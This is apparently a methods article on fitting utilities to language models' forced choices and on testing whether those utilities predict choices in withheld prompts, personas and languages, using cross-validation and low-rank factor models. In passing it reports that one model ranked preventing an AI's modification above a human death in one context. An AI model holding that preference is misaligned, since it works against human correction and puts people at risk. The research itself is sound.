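# Testing estimates of language model preferences by predicting choices in withheld contexts

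## Forced choices, fitted utilities and the contexts that surround them

Researchers estimate a language model's preferences by repeatedly making it choose between two options and fitting numbers to its answers. These numbers rank the options and can reveal leanings that nobody intended. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calculated from such choices that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Such estimates are of little use unless they also predict the model's choices when the question is reworded, asked in another language, or asked while the model plays a character.

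Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between receiving a sum of money and receiving a car, labelled A and B, and to reply with a single letter. At $10,000 it chose the money in either order, and at $1,000 it chose the car. At $3,000, where the two were worth about the same, it answered "A" in both orders, so its choice depended on which option was listed first.

The wording of the question might also affect the choice. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, suggest that asking which item a model would "select first", instead of which it prefers, could favour items that come early in the alphabet. They tried 50 near-identical wordings on pairs of names, numbers and invented cities, and found that the wording strengthened or weakened particular preferences, usually for no reason they could discern. Instructions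 about the model's character have a more obvious effect. When Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, told models "you adore cheese", the models' choices among cheese-related tasks shifted. A line about adoring cars could presumably settle the choice between the car and the $3,000. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports that translating 18 forced-choice dilemmas into English reversed between two and six answers in each of eight models. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) also finds that models' moral judgments differ systematically between languages.

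### From answers to numbers

An *item* is something the model can prefer or reject, such as an outcome, a task or an organisation. A *forced choice* is a question that requires the model to pick one of two items. Mazeika and colleagues assembled 500 items, each a short description of a possible state of the world, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. They showed pairs of these items to 23 models, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer.

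For most experiments they ran each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1.0, which lets a model's answers vary from run to run. They did this for both orders of each pair, giving twenty answers per pair. If fifteen of the twenty favour x over y, the estimated probability that the model prefers x is 0.75.

Five hundred items form 124,750 pairs, so comparing every pair would take about 2.5 million answers from each model, or about 20 per pair. Mazeika and colleagues query only some of the pairs. They start with random pairs, chosen so that every item appears equally often, and fit a first set of scores. They then repeatedly query new pairs whose items have similar scores and few comparisons so far, refitting the scores each time. For the same number of queries, this gave more accurate scores than picking pairs at random. That makes sense, because a model's choice between very different items,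 such as a kayak and an asteroid impact, is easy to predict and adds little information.

The procedure tilts the data towards close choices, where presentation matters most. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investment portfolios. Moving an option to another position, or adding a third option that was plainly worse, changed how strongly a model favoured one portfolio. The order of preference stayed relatively stable, and the effect became visible only when a model was nearly indifferent between the portfolios.

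To turn answers into scores, Mazeika and colleagues use a Thurstone model. It gives every item an average utility μ and a spread σ. Each time the model compares x with y, a utility for each item comes out of a bell curve with that average and spread, and the item with the higher draw wins. The chance that x wins is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve, which converts a gap in standard deviations into a probability. Fitting consists of searching for the values of μ and σ that best reproduce the observed shares of answers. The resulting μ of an item is its *fitted utility*.

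Suppose the car has μ = 1.2 and σ = 0.6, and the money has μ = 0.4 and σ = 0.8. The difference in utility then has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the model should pick the car with probability Φ(0.8), or about 0.79. Doubling both spreads halves the standardised gap to 0.4 and lowers the probability to 0.66, although the average utilities have not changed. Only differences between utilities enter the formula, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

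The idea dates from 1927, when Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, proposed a rule for comparisons of physical stimuli that would also serve for things with no physical measure, among them opinions on disputed public issues. Many studies of language models use a simpler relative, the Bradley–Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper by R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry. It gives each item a single score θ and no spread of its own:

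P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θx − θy))

Under Bradley–Terry, a gap of 0.8 gives a probability of 0.69, and matching the 0.79 of the Thurstone example takes a gap of about 1.31. Scores from the two models are therefore on different scales and are not directly comparable. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) proves that, under plausible constraints, Bradley–Terry is the simplest model of paired comparisons by an explicit measure of simplicity.

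Buchanan and Foster point out that a language model's rule for choosing its next token (a word or piece of a word) has the same mathematical form. The relative odds of "A" and "B" depend only on the difference between two internal scores. If a model's internals are open, researchers can read these scores directly instead of sampling answers. But the scores are for the letters in one prompt. A fitted utility assumes that the car has the same score in every pair, which the architecture doesn't guarantee.

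### What a forced choice leaves out

The format allows no ties, so a model without a preference still has to answer with a letter. Mazeika and colleagues argue that GPT-4o's tendency to answer "A" to the $3,000 question expresses indifference. Averaging over both orders of the options turns such a pair into a 50–50 split, and the fitted utilities predicted held-out comparisons markedly better with this averaging. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) is stricter and treats a choice that flips with the order or labels of the options as a response to surface form, not a preference.

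Indifference seems to be the right explanation for GPT-4o's choices about the car, because the letter stops affecting them once the sums are further apart. That explanation is less persuasive for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which picked the first-listed name in 82% of Blumer and colleagues' comparisons. Either the model is indifferent between most names, or its bias towards the first position overrides real preferences. Averaging over the two orders gives roughly the same 50–50 split in both cases.

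Indifference may be common. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing abstract values such as truthfulness and privacy. The models gave one of these answers in at least 48% of comparisons, and some did so every time. A utility fitted to forced choices still ranks one value in each of those pairs above the other, though the difference may be small.

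The choices described so far mostly concern *stated preferences*, which are what a model says it prefers when its answer has no consequences. *Revealed preferences* are what a model's choices show when it must act on them. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), for example, a model picked one of two tasks and then had to start work on it. Mahajan and colleagues use "revealed" more broadly, to include choices in described moral dilemmas, where the model faces no consequences.

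In both cases a preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another. Wang and colleagues adopt this definition to set aside the question of whether AI systems are conscious or feel pleasure, so a fitted utility does not show whether a model has experiences.

### Contexts, factors and loadings

The *context* of a forced choice is everything around it other than the items being compared: the prompt wording, the persona, the language and the preceding conversation. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) fitted Thurstone utilities to 50 outcomes separately in five contexts. In four of them the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and in the fifth it received only the question. The bare question produced rankings further from the rest than any context except Reddit, and the model hedged most in its reasoning there.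 Researchers who treat the plain prompt as a neutral baseline are therefore measuring preferences in one of many possible contexts.

Their results can be read as showing either that preferences are stable across contexts or that they are not. Across the 50 outcomes, the rankings from any two contexts had an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. Yet 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another also varied. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. In the school-essay context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a modification of an AI above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video-script context and for none in the other three contexts. The high correlation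 comes largely from comparisons that hardly any context could change, such as a life saved against a debt. All of these figures compare rankings that the researchers had already fitted in full, so none of them tests a prediction about a context left out of the fitting.

A *factor* is a pattern of scores over items that several contexts share, and a *loading* is how strongly, and with which sign, a context expresses that factor. Suppose one factor scores saving a child from a terminal illness at 2 and receiving a car at 0, while another scores the same items at 0 and 1. A context with loadings of 1 and 0.5 gives saving the child a utility of 2 and receiving the car a utility of 0.5. A villainous persona with loadings of −1 and 0.5 gives them utilities of −2 and 0.5. The choice switches from the child to the car, even though the car's utility is the same in both contexts.

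Real personas may need this kind of flexibility. Gilg and colleagues fitted utilities over tasks for the default assistant and for an "evil" persona, and the two sets had a correlation of −0.146. A complete reversal of the assistant's preferences would give a correlation of −1, so a value this close to zero suggests that the persona reverses some preferences and keeps or reshuffles others. Several factors could capture that pattern, as could an entirely separate set of preferences.

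### The claim under test

The claim is that a language model's choices in many contexts come from one set of latent preferences. A low-rank model expresses this by explaining the utilities in those contexts with a few factors, which are fixed patterns of preference. Only the loadings on these factors change with context. Alternatively, the language model may have different preferences in each context, which overlap mainly because nearly everyone would rank some items the same way.

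Utilities that fit a model's choices well in one context may not predict its behavior in another. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models in four domains and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. Those choices came from the same format as the fitting data, so the result shows only that the models' answers were orderly in that format. Offering the models their preferred outcomes as a reward for good writing did not improve what they wrote.

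Coherent utilities are also easy to obtain for characters. Mazeika and colleagues fitted them for simulated American politicians, using prompts that open with a line such as "You are Joe Biden." The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those of the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. If one line of text can produce coherent utilities, then coherent utilities under the default prompt could equally belong to the default character or to something that persists across all characters.

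Even within one context, a single ranking can miss part of a model's preferences. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and atomic half-lives. In one dilemma about a runaway car, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models, which assume a single ranking with independent noise, cannot produce such a cycle in their underlying probabilities. Inconsistencies remained when the researchers held the prompt and the order of the options fixed, and a mixture of several rankings often predicted held-out pairs better than a single ranking did. A standard fit would average over those rankings and could still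 reproduce most of the choices.

A model's fit to the data used to estimate it does not show whether extra factors are useful, because each added factor improves that fit or leaves it unchanged. With as many factors as contexts, the model can give each context its own factor and reproduce any utilities, even ones with nothing in common. Choices in a *withheld context* play no part in estimating the factors, so the factors can predict them only if that context shares patterns with the others.

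## What can be withheld: comparisons, items, contexts or all three

A researcher can set choices aside for testing by withholding single pairs of items, some items altogether, whole contexts, or items and contexts together. A good score means something different in each case, so "held-out accuracy" is hard to interpret without knowing how the researcher split the data.

The same problem arises in pharmacology, where researchers predict how tightly a drug binds to a protein. In *Toward more realistic drug–target interaction predictions*, Pahikkala, Airola and colleagues (2014) used a table of 68 drugs and 442 proteins. They scored a predictor by how often it put two measured drug–protein combinations in the right order, so guessing would score 50%. The score was 88.3% when they withheld cells of the table at random, 86.1% for proteins missing from the fitting data, 74.8% for missing drugs,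 and 67.0% when both the drug and the protein were missing. The same four tests can be run on preferences, with items in place of drugs and contexts in place of proteins.

### What each test can establish

The easiest test withholds some pairs of items in a context and fits the predictor to other pairs from the same context. Both items in a withheld pair still appear in the fitted data, compared with other items. Zhou and Ackerman's 94.4% comes from withheld pairs of this kind. If the test succeeds, a researcher can predict choices for pairs that nobody tested, which is useful when there are too many pairs to test them all. The test doesn't show what the model would choose if someone reworded the question.

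An item that the model has never compared has no fitted utility, so the predictor has to estimate one from other information, such as the item's wording. Pahikkala and colleagues found that predictions for new drugs stayed at chance level without information on how similar the drugs were, and a predictor with no description of a new item would presumably fail in the same way. Accurate predictions for new items would let researchers anticipate choices about options missing from the original list, provided they resemble the options on it. How close the resemblance must be depends on what else the researcher withholds. For example, choices about a kayak are easy to predict if the fitted items include a canoe. Gilg and colleagues set a harder test by withholding one whole topic of tasks at a time.

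A forced choice involves two items, and one or both can be new. *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction* uses a scheme by Park and Marcotte that scores pairs of proteins separately, according to whether both, one or neither appeared in the fitting data. Preference studies would benefit from the same scheme, because a choice with one new item can be easy to predict with almost no knowledge of that item, for example when the other item is an asteroid impact.

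In a new context with familiar items, the predictor can use data on how the model ranks those items in other contexts. It may also use a few *calibration choices*, which come from the withheld context and serve only to estimate that context's loadings. Without these or a description of the context, it can only apply a ranking derived from the other contexts. That ranking may score well if the contexts' rankings are as similar as those Trhlik and colleagues compared. A clearly better score than that ranking achieves would support the claim that contexts share factors. Researchers could then predict most of a model's choices in another context of the same kind after asking only a few questions there.

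Testing new items in a new context would support the broadest predictions, but it requires discarding much of the data. Pahikkala and colleagues divided the drugs and the proteins into three parts each and tested on one of the nine resulting blocks at a time. They had to discard every other block that shared drugs or proteins with the test block, which left four for fitting. The loss is larger with forced choices because each involves two items. If a researcher withholds a third of the items and a third of the contexts, about 30% of the choices remain for fitting, and only about 4% pair two new items in a new context. Choices between familiar items in the new contexts, about 15% of the total, can be used for calibration.

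The order of difficulty varies between datasets. In a second dataset, with 1,421 drugs and only 156 proteins, Pahikkala and colleagues scored 73.6% on new drugs and 66.6% on new proteins, the reverse of the order in the first dataset. A study with hundreds of items and five contexts may likewise find new contexts much harder to predict than new items, because there are so few contexts to learn from.

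### How a random split leaks

Suppose a researcher asks a model about all six pairs of four items in three contexts, then withholds six of the eighteen comparisons at random. The table shows one possible outcome, with each comparison counted once for each of its two items.

| Item | Plain prompt | Reworded prompt | Villainous persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving a car | 1 fitted, 2 withheld | 3 fitted, 0 withheld | 2 fitted, 1 withheld |
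| Receiving $3,000 | 2 fitted, 1 withheld | 2 fitted, 1 withheld | 2 fitted, 1 withheld |
| Receiving a kayak | 2 fitted, 1 withheld | 2 fitted, 1 withheld | 2 fitted, 1 withheld |
| Saving a child | 3 fitted, 0 withheld | 1 fitted, 2 withheld | 2 fitted, 1 withheld |

Every item and every context appears on both sides of the split. The two comparisons withheld under the plain prompt are the car against the money and the car against the kayak. Both pairs remain in the fit under the reworded prompt, so a predictor that copies those answers will probably be right. Statisticians call this *leakage*, meaning that information about the test answers reaches the predictor through the fitting data. It is hard to avoid in studies that repeat their questions. For example, Chawla and colleagues asked about every pair in four wordings and both orders. If answers collected this way were split at random,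 the fit would nearly always include other answers about the same pair.

Leakage can let a crude predictor score as well as a sophisticated one. *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction* (Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri, 2026) compared predictors of links between drugs and proteins. Under random splits, a rule that ignored the drug and used only each protein's share of positive records did about as well as advanced models. On test sets rebuilt so that each drug and each protein had roughly as many positive as negative records, such crude rules fell close to chance, and the advanced model tested on them lost most of its apparent skill. The equivalent for preferences is a rule that always picks the item with the higher overall share of wins. This rule ignores context but would still predict the choice between the child and the kayak correctly in almost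 every case.

Ahmadian and colleagues prefer balanced test sets to withholding drugs or proteins altogether, which they think leaves too little usable data. For preferences, a balanced test set can expose a predictor that relies on each item's overall popularity, but it can't show how well the predictor would do in a context it wasn't fitted on.

### Unseen amounts of a familiar thing

Some tests withhold only pairs, although they seem to involve new items. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) varied how much of a valued quality an item contains. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write three less desirable and three more desirable versions of each, changing one quality at a time. After several checks, they kept 100 of the resulting seven-step ladders. Sixteen model configurations then chose between each step and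 each of 30 fixed comparison statements, 20 times per pair. If a model values the quality consistently, its rate of choosing the ladder item should never fall as the steps become more desirable.

On average, only 59.5% of the seven-point curves met this condition, yet when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. Even a dip from 0.50 to 0.48 counts as a failure, and Ajayi and colleagues concede that models may be unable to tell some neighbouring steps apart. A flat curve passes, however, which probably helped Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on. It had the highest share of passing curves, at 80.1%, but only 58.0% of its curves showed a statistically reliable upward trend.

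Ajayi and colleagues tested whether step numbers help predict the model's choices. For each ladder, they fitted a regression on 80% of the step–statement pairs and predicted the choices in the other 20%. The regression has a separate baseline for each comparison statement and one slope for the step number. They measured its accuracy by AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen trial in which the model picked the ladder item than to one in which it did not. The average AUC was 91.8%, compared with 66.4% when they shuffled the step numbers.

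This split withholds new pairs of items that also appear in the fitted comparisons. The comparison of step 6 with one statement may be withheld, but the fit will typically still include its comparisons with most of the other 29. To test unseen amounts, a researcher would have to withhold steps 6 and 7 against every statement and predict them from steps 1 to 5. The slope gives a forecast for those steps, which would probably get the overall direction right but, given how many curves contain reversals, often misplace neighbouring steps.

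The ladders also exclude items that differ only in a number, such as receiving $50 or $10,000, so Ajayi and colleagues' results don't show whether a utility fitted to sums up to $10,000 extends to $20,000. They do give a reason to check a line drawn through the known points before relying on it. The line's reliability may also depend on the subject. With reasoning switched off, 68% of curves passed for items about life and species, compared with 38% for items about personal freedom, although these figures come from only four and three ladders, respectively.

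### Withholding near-duplicates together

Withholding a context tests little if the predictor is fitted on another context that is nearly the same. In Mazeika and colleagues' work, for example, the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had nearly the same utilities. A predictor fitted on one would predict the other's choices well even if it had learned nothing general about personas. The same applies to paraphrases of one template, and perhaps to related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese.

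Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings*, illustrate the problem with the extreme case of a cluster whose records are all identical. A random split can then put the same record in both the fitting data and the test data. Records that are similar but not identical cause a weaker version of the same effect. The usual remedy is *grouped cross-validation*. Ordinary cross-validation divides the records into parts, withholds each part in turn and fits on the rest. The grouped version also keeps all the records from a cluster in the same part.

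The choice of what to withhold can make a large difference to estimated accuracy. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give a constructed example with brain recordings from 30 people, each cut into 20 segments. Accuracy is 97.0% when segments from the same person can appear in both the training and test data, and 71.0% when all segments from the tested person are withheld from training. In Hornung and colleagues' simulations, however, ignoring the clusters usually made the estimated error only slightly too low, and with 50 clusters the effect was hardly noticeable. The underestimate was considerable in many of the simulations where one of the predictor's inputs was the same for every record in a cluster. Preference data look more like the data in those simulations, because the text of a persona instruction is the same for every choice made under it.

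As Hornung and colleagues point out, a random split is still appropriate if the predictor will only face contexts from the fitting data. This applies to a company that uses one fixed set of instructions and wants to fill in missing comparisons. For other purposes, the claim being tested should determine which contexts are withheld together. A test of predictions under new templates should withhold each template with all its paraphrases, and a test of predictions for new types of character should withhold all the similar personas at once. It is safer to group contexts by their descriptions, before looking at the choices, because grouping them by how similarly the model chose would make the test contexts artificially unlike the rest.

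Some groups have no clear boundary. For geographical data, Hornung and colleagues describe a buffer zone around the test locations, with records from that zone excluded from both fitting and testing. A researcher testing predictions in Portuguese could similarly drop Spanish and Italian from the fit. A large dataset may also contain few groups, and therefore little evidence about transfer to new ones. Baygin and colleagues note that ten thousand images from three medical centres provide only three tests of transfer to a new centre. By the same reasoning, Blumer and colleagues' 50 near-identical wordings would count as roughly one context.

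Researchers already use grouped splits to compare language models. Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, predict a model's benchmark score from its answers to a few of the questions. They sort up to 95 models into families by architecture and training, so that all Llama variants belong together. In each run they withhold one family, sample reference models from the others and draw a random set of questions. They then place every model in an eight-dimensional space where models with similar answers lie close together. A regression fitted only on the reference models predicts the withheld models' scores from their positions.

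With four questions from a mathematics benchmark, the predictions were off by 0.105 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while simply marking the four answers gave an error of 0.167. With 64 questions, marking the answers was more accurate, with an error of 0.039 against 0.070 for the predictions. The few questions correspond to the calibration choices in a preference test, and the models correspond to contexts. However, the withheld family's answers help to determine the eight-dimensional space, which would be too lax for a preference test, because choices from a withheld context must not influence the factors.

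Helm and colleagues call their estimates conservative because someone evaluating a new Llama model would normally have results from older ones. This is true of most practical uses of their method. For a model from an unfamiliar family, though, the estimates match the actual situation, so they aren't conservative.

### Choosing the number of factors

Researchers usually have to use the data to choose the number of factors in a low-rank model. Suppose a researcher tries one to eight factors, scores each version on the withheld contexts and reports the best result. Those contexts have then helped to choose the model, and the best of the eight scores is probably partly luck. A constructed example by Baygin and colleagues illustrates how much this kind of reuse can inflate a score. The labels to be predicted are random, so no method can truly beat 50%. Selecting the most promising inputs on the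 full data before cross-validation gives an accuracy of 93.3%, while selecting them again within each fitting set gives 51.7%.

Nested cross-validation avoids the problem by choosing the settings inside the fitting data. With twelve groups of contexts, it could work like this:

1. Withhold two groups for the test.
2. Divide the other ten groups into five parts. For each number of factors from one to eight, fit on four parts and predict the fifth, until each part has had its turn.
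3. Take the number of factors with the best average score and refit the model on all ten groups.
4. Estimate the loadings of the test contexts from their calibration choices, and predict their remaining choices once.
5. Repeat with the next two groups until all twelve have served as test groups.

This takes 246 fits, with forty trial fits and one refit in each of six rounds. Near-duplicates must also stay together in step 2. Baygin and colleagues warn that the inner comparison can otherwise favour settings that exploit the duplicates, even though the outer test remains clean. Here it would probably favour too many factors, because a factor that captures the quirks of one template looks useful when the inner test contains a paraphrase of that template. The inner comparison should also use the same number of calibration choices per context as the final test. It can withhold items along with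 contexts, as Owen and Perry (2009) do with the rows and columns of a table to choose the rank in *Bi-cross-validation of the SVD and the nonnegative matrix factorization*.

The number of factors selected may differ across the six rounds, so the score applies to the whole procedure, including the selection, rather than to a model with any particular number of factors. Nesting is unnecessary if the researcher fixes the number of factors and all other settings in advance, or sets aside a large enough set of contexts and uses it only once. If the researcher then changes the model because of the result, those contexts have become part of its development, and the revised model has to be tested on new ones.

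## How a low-rank model predicts choices in a withheld context

A low-rank model can predict choices in a withheld context because most of its parameters describe the items, and researchers can estimate those from other contexts. The new context adds only its loadings and a position bias. The accuracy of their estimates depends largely on whether researchers have any choices from the new context.

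### The choice model

Suppose a prompt in context c lists item i first and item j second. The probability that the language model picks i is then

P(i over j in context c) = σ(λc·(fi − fj) + bc)

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), not the spread in Thurstone's model. The vector fi holds item i's score on each factor, and λc holds the context's loading on each factor. The dot product λc·fi, the sum of the products of matching entries, is the utility of item i in context c. The position bias bc is positive if the model tends to favour whichever item comes first in that context.

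Fitting a separate utility for each of 500 items in each of 12 contexts takes 6,000 numbers. A model with two factors takes 1,000 item scores and 24 loadings. Adding a thirteenth context would take two more loadings and a position bias, compared with 500 more numbers for separate utilities.

The table shows a made-up example with one factor and no position bias. Each utility is the item's score multiplied by the context's loading.

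| Context | Loading | A child is saved (score 2) | A school is repaired (score 1) | A shop burns down (score −1) | A town is flooded (score −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Reworded prompt | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | −0.8 | −1.6 |
| Villainous persona | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The persona's negative loading reverses the ranking, and its smaller magnitude makes the choices less decisive. Under the plain prompt, the model chooses the saved child over the flooded town with probability σ(4), or 0.98. Under the persona, it chooses the flooded town with probability σ(2), or 0.88.

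The low-rank model still implies a single ranking within any one context, so adding factors can't reproduce the cycles that Chawla and colleagues found. Their mixture of rankings can, but it makes language models harder to compare, because two models could match in aggregate while their component rankings differ.

### Fitting and calibration

Researchers fit the model by searching for the scores, loadings and biases that make the observed choices most probable. One way is to alternate between two regressions. They first hold the item scores fixed and estimate each context's loadings by ordinary logistic regression, with the differences fi − fj as inputs and bc as the intercept. They then hold the loadings fixed and estimate the item scores with a similar regression. They repeat the two steps until the fit stops improving. A penalty on large values keeps the estimates finite when the language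 model answers some questions the same way every time.

The result can depend on the random starting values. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, fitted such a model to people's choices between chatbot responses. Changing the starting values shifted its accuracy on validation data by about 3 percentage points, compared with about 0.1 for changing the penalty. They therefore used the same starting values for every version when comparing penalties.

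For a new context, the researcher freezes the item scores and fits only the loadings, by regression on the calibration choices. Suppose the villainous persona also has a position bias. When it chooses between the repaired school and the burnt shop, it picks the school 38% of the time if the school comes first and 18% of the time if it comes second. The log-odds are about −0.5 and −1.5. Their average, −1.0, is due to preference. Dividing this by 2, the difference between the two items' scores, gives a loading of −0.5. The position bias is half the difference between the log-odds, or 0.5. With answers in only one order, the researcher could not have separated preference from position bias for this pair.

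The loading is quite uncertain after only a few answers. If there is no position bias, five answers about the school and the shop give a standard error of about 0.50, which is as large as the loading itself, so even its sign is uncertain. Twenty answers reduce the error to 0.25 and eighty to 0.13. Twenty answers about the child and the flood, whose scores differ by 4, would give 0.17. If two items have the same score, the researcher learns nothing about the loading by asking about them, however many times. Good calibration pairs therefore differ from the close pairs that Mazeika and colleagues sought out when estimating utilities within one context. With several factors, the researcher needs at least as many different pairs as factors, and the pairs together must vary on every factor.

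The last step is to put the estimated loadings and bias into the formula and predict all the choices in the new context except those used for calibration.

### With and without choices from the new context

Without calibration choices, the simplest option is to give the new context the average loadings of the others. In the example, the average of 1 and 0.8 is 0.9, so the villainous persona would appear to value the saved child at 1.8. The alternative is to fit a regression that predicts loadings from features of the prompt, such as its length, its language or a numerical summary of its meaning. The regression could predict a negative loading for the villain, but probably only if the fitted contexts included similar characters. It also needs many contexts, because each one provides only one example of how features relate to loadings.

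Calibration choices, a sample of the model's choices in the withheld context, let the researcher detect a reversal that the other contexts didn't suggest. They make prediction easier, but the result supports a narrower claim. A study that predicts 90% of choices after 50 calibration choices per context has shown that a small sample of choices in a context can predict most of the rest, but not that anyone could predict the model's behaviour under a new system prompt before running it. A paper might describe either result as "generalisation to unseen contexts".

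Research on human preferences has tested the calibrated case, with people in place of contexts. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong et al., 2025) fitted a few shared reward functions to the choices of one group of people, froze them, and estimated only each new person's weights from a few comparisons. On PRISM, a collection of feedback on chatbots from 1,500 people in 75 countries, it reported 71.0% accuracy for new people, compared with 61.0% for a single reward function for everyone.

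Eldagla and colleagues later found that the released code formatted the preferred responses as plain text and the rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks, so a predictor could recognise the rejected response by its punctuation. When they corrected the formatting, held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the general-purpose reward model that the method started from. Bose and colleagues' published figures came from the faulty preprocessing, so they are not good evidence for calibration.

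In their own test, Eldagla and colleagues fitted shared preferences to 140 people and calibrated on 5, 10, 25 or 50 choices from each of 60 others. Calibration never beat giving the new person the average weights, and with five choices it was 1.2 points worse because the weights fitted noise. People's preferences in the data might hardly differ, or the method might be unable to find the differences. To check, they planted two groups with opposite preferences in the PRISM data, and accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%. The method can evidently recover strong differences, but it may still miss weaker ones.

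Contexts for a language model could resemble either case. A paraphrase probably differs too little from the average for a few calibration choices to help. A persona that reverses some preferences, like the one Gilg and colleagues tested, may differ enough. A sensible compromise is to penalise departures from the average loadings, so that a context's loadings move away from the average only when its calibration choices provide good evidence for the change. Another is to track the uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) infers a distribution for each new person from a small set of choices and derives the weights from it.

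The model also has to allow negative weights. Bose and colleagues require each person's weights to be zero or more and to add up to one, so with a single factor everyone has the same ranking. On artificial users with conflicting tastes, Eldagla and colleagues measured an accuracy of 50.9% for that version and 89.0% for one that allows negative weights. The restricted version needed a second factor, in effect the reverse of the first, to reach 88.8%.

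### Predicting a block of the table

Owen and Perry devised bi-cross-validation for tables of numbers. For preferences, the table can hold fitted utilities, with a row for each context and a column for each item. The method withholds some rows and some columns, which divides the table into four blocks. If the saved child is withheld under the villainous persona, the blocks are:

- A, the withheld utility of the saved child under the persona
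- B = (−0.5, 0.5, 1.0), the persona's other utilities
- C = (2, 1.6), written as a column, the utilities of the saved child in the other contexts
- D, everything else, with rows (1, −1, −2) and (0.8, −0.8, −1.6).

The prediction for A is B·D⁺·C, where D⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of D, a substitute for the inverse when a table doesn't have one. Before computing D⁺, the researcher replaces D with the closest table of rank k, meaning the closest one that k factors can produce. Owen and Perry prove that the prediction is exact if the whole table and D both have rank k.

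In the example D has rank 1, since it is the product of the loadings (1, 0.8) and the scores (1, −1, −2). The calculation then falls into two parts. Comparing B with the scores gives the persona's loading:

(−0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) + 1.0 × (−2)) / (1² + 1² + 2²) = −3 / 6 = −0.5

Comparing C with the loadings gives the score of the saved child:

(2 × 1 + 1.6 × 0.8) / (1² + 0.8²) = 3.28 / 1.64 = 2

Their product is −1.0, the true value. Averaging the child's utilities in the other two contexts gives 1.8, which has the wrong sign. The persona's utility for the flooded town is 1.0, so the saved child has a 12% chance of being chosen over it using the correct utility, but a 69% chance using the average.

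B serves the same purpose here as calibration choices, and the prediction without them is the average, 1.8. The method also assumes that every row has the same zero point, which fitted utilities don't guarantee. Adding 1 to all the persona's utilities changes none of its choices, but the prediction for the saved child becomes −1.67, while the true value after the shift is 0. The researcher can avoid this by subtracting each row's utility for one reference item from the whole row, or by fitting the choice model directly, since it uses only differences between items.

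### Noise and preferences peculiar to one context

In practice, utilities contain errors because the researcher estimates them from a limited number of answers. Suppose each of the eleven known numbers in the example is off by 0.1, so that D has rows (1.1, −1.1, −2.1) and (0.9, −0.9, −1.7), B is (−0.4, 0.4, 1.1) and C is (1.9, 1.7). Cutting D to rank 1 gives a prediction of −0.92, still close to −1.0.

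The errors add a second, very weak pattern to D, and keeping it ruins the prediction. At rank 2, the method represents the persona as −15.5 times the plain prompt plus 18.5 times the reworded prompt. This combination reproduces all three known utilities of the persona exactly, yet it predicts 2.0 for the saved child. This example is unlucky, since a different set of errors, also of 0.1 each, gives −0.90 at rank 2. But the bad prediction can't be detected from the fit to the known utilities, because that fit is perfect.

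Lowering the rank doesn't help predict a preference that exists in only one context. Suppose the villain cares about children and values the saved child at 1.5. Nothing in B, C or D reflects this, so the prediction remains −1.0 at any rank. Owen and Perry discuss a table that is zero except for a single entry, and they think it is desirable to miss that entry, since it could easily be noise. But for someone studying a language model, that entry may be the most important preference in the table.

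An unusual preference about a calibration item can distort predictions for other items. Suppose the villain values the saved child at −1.0 as before, but lives in the town and values its flooding at −2.0 instead of 1.0. The estimated loading changes from −0.5 to 0.5, and the prediction for the saved child becomes 1.0. With only three known utilities, one exception outweighs the other two. Spreading the calibration choices over many items makes such a reversal less likely.

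### Choosing the number of factors

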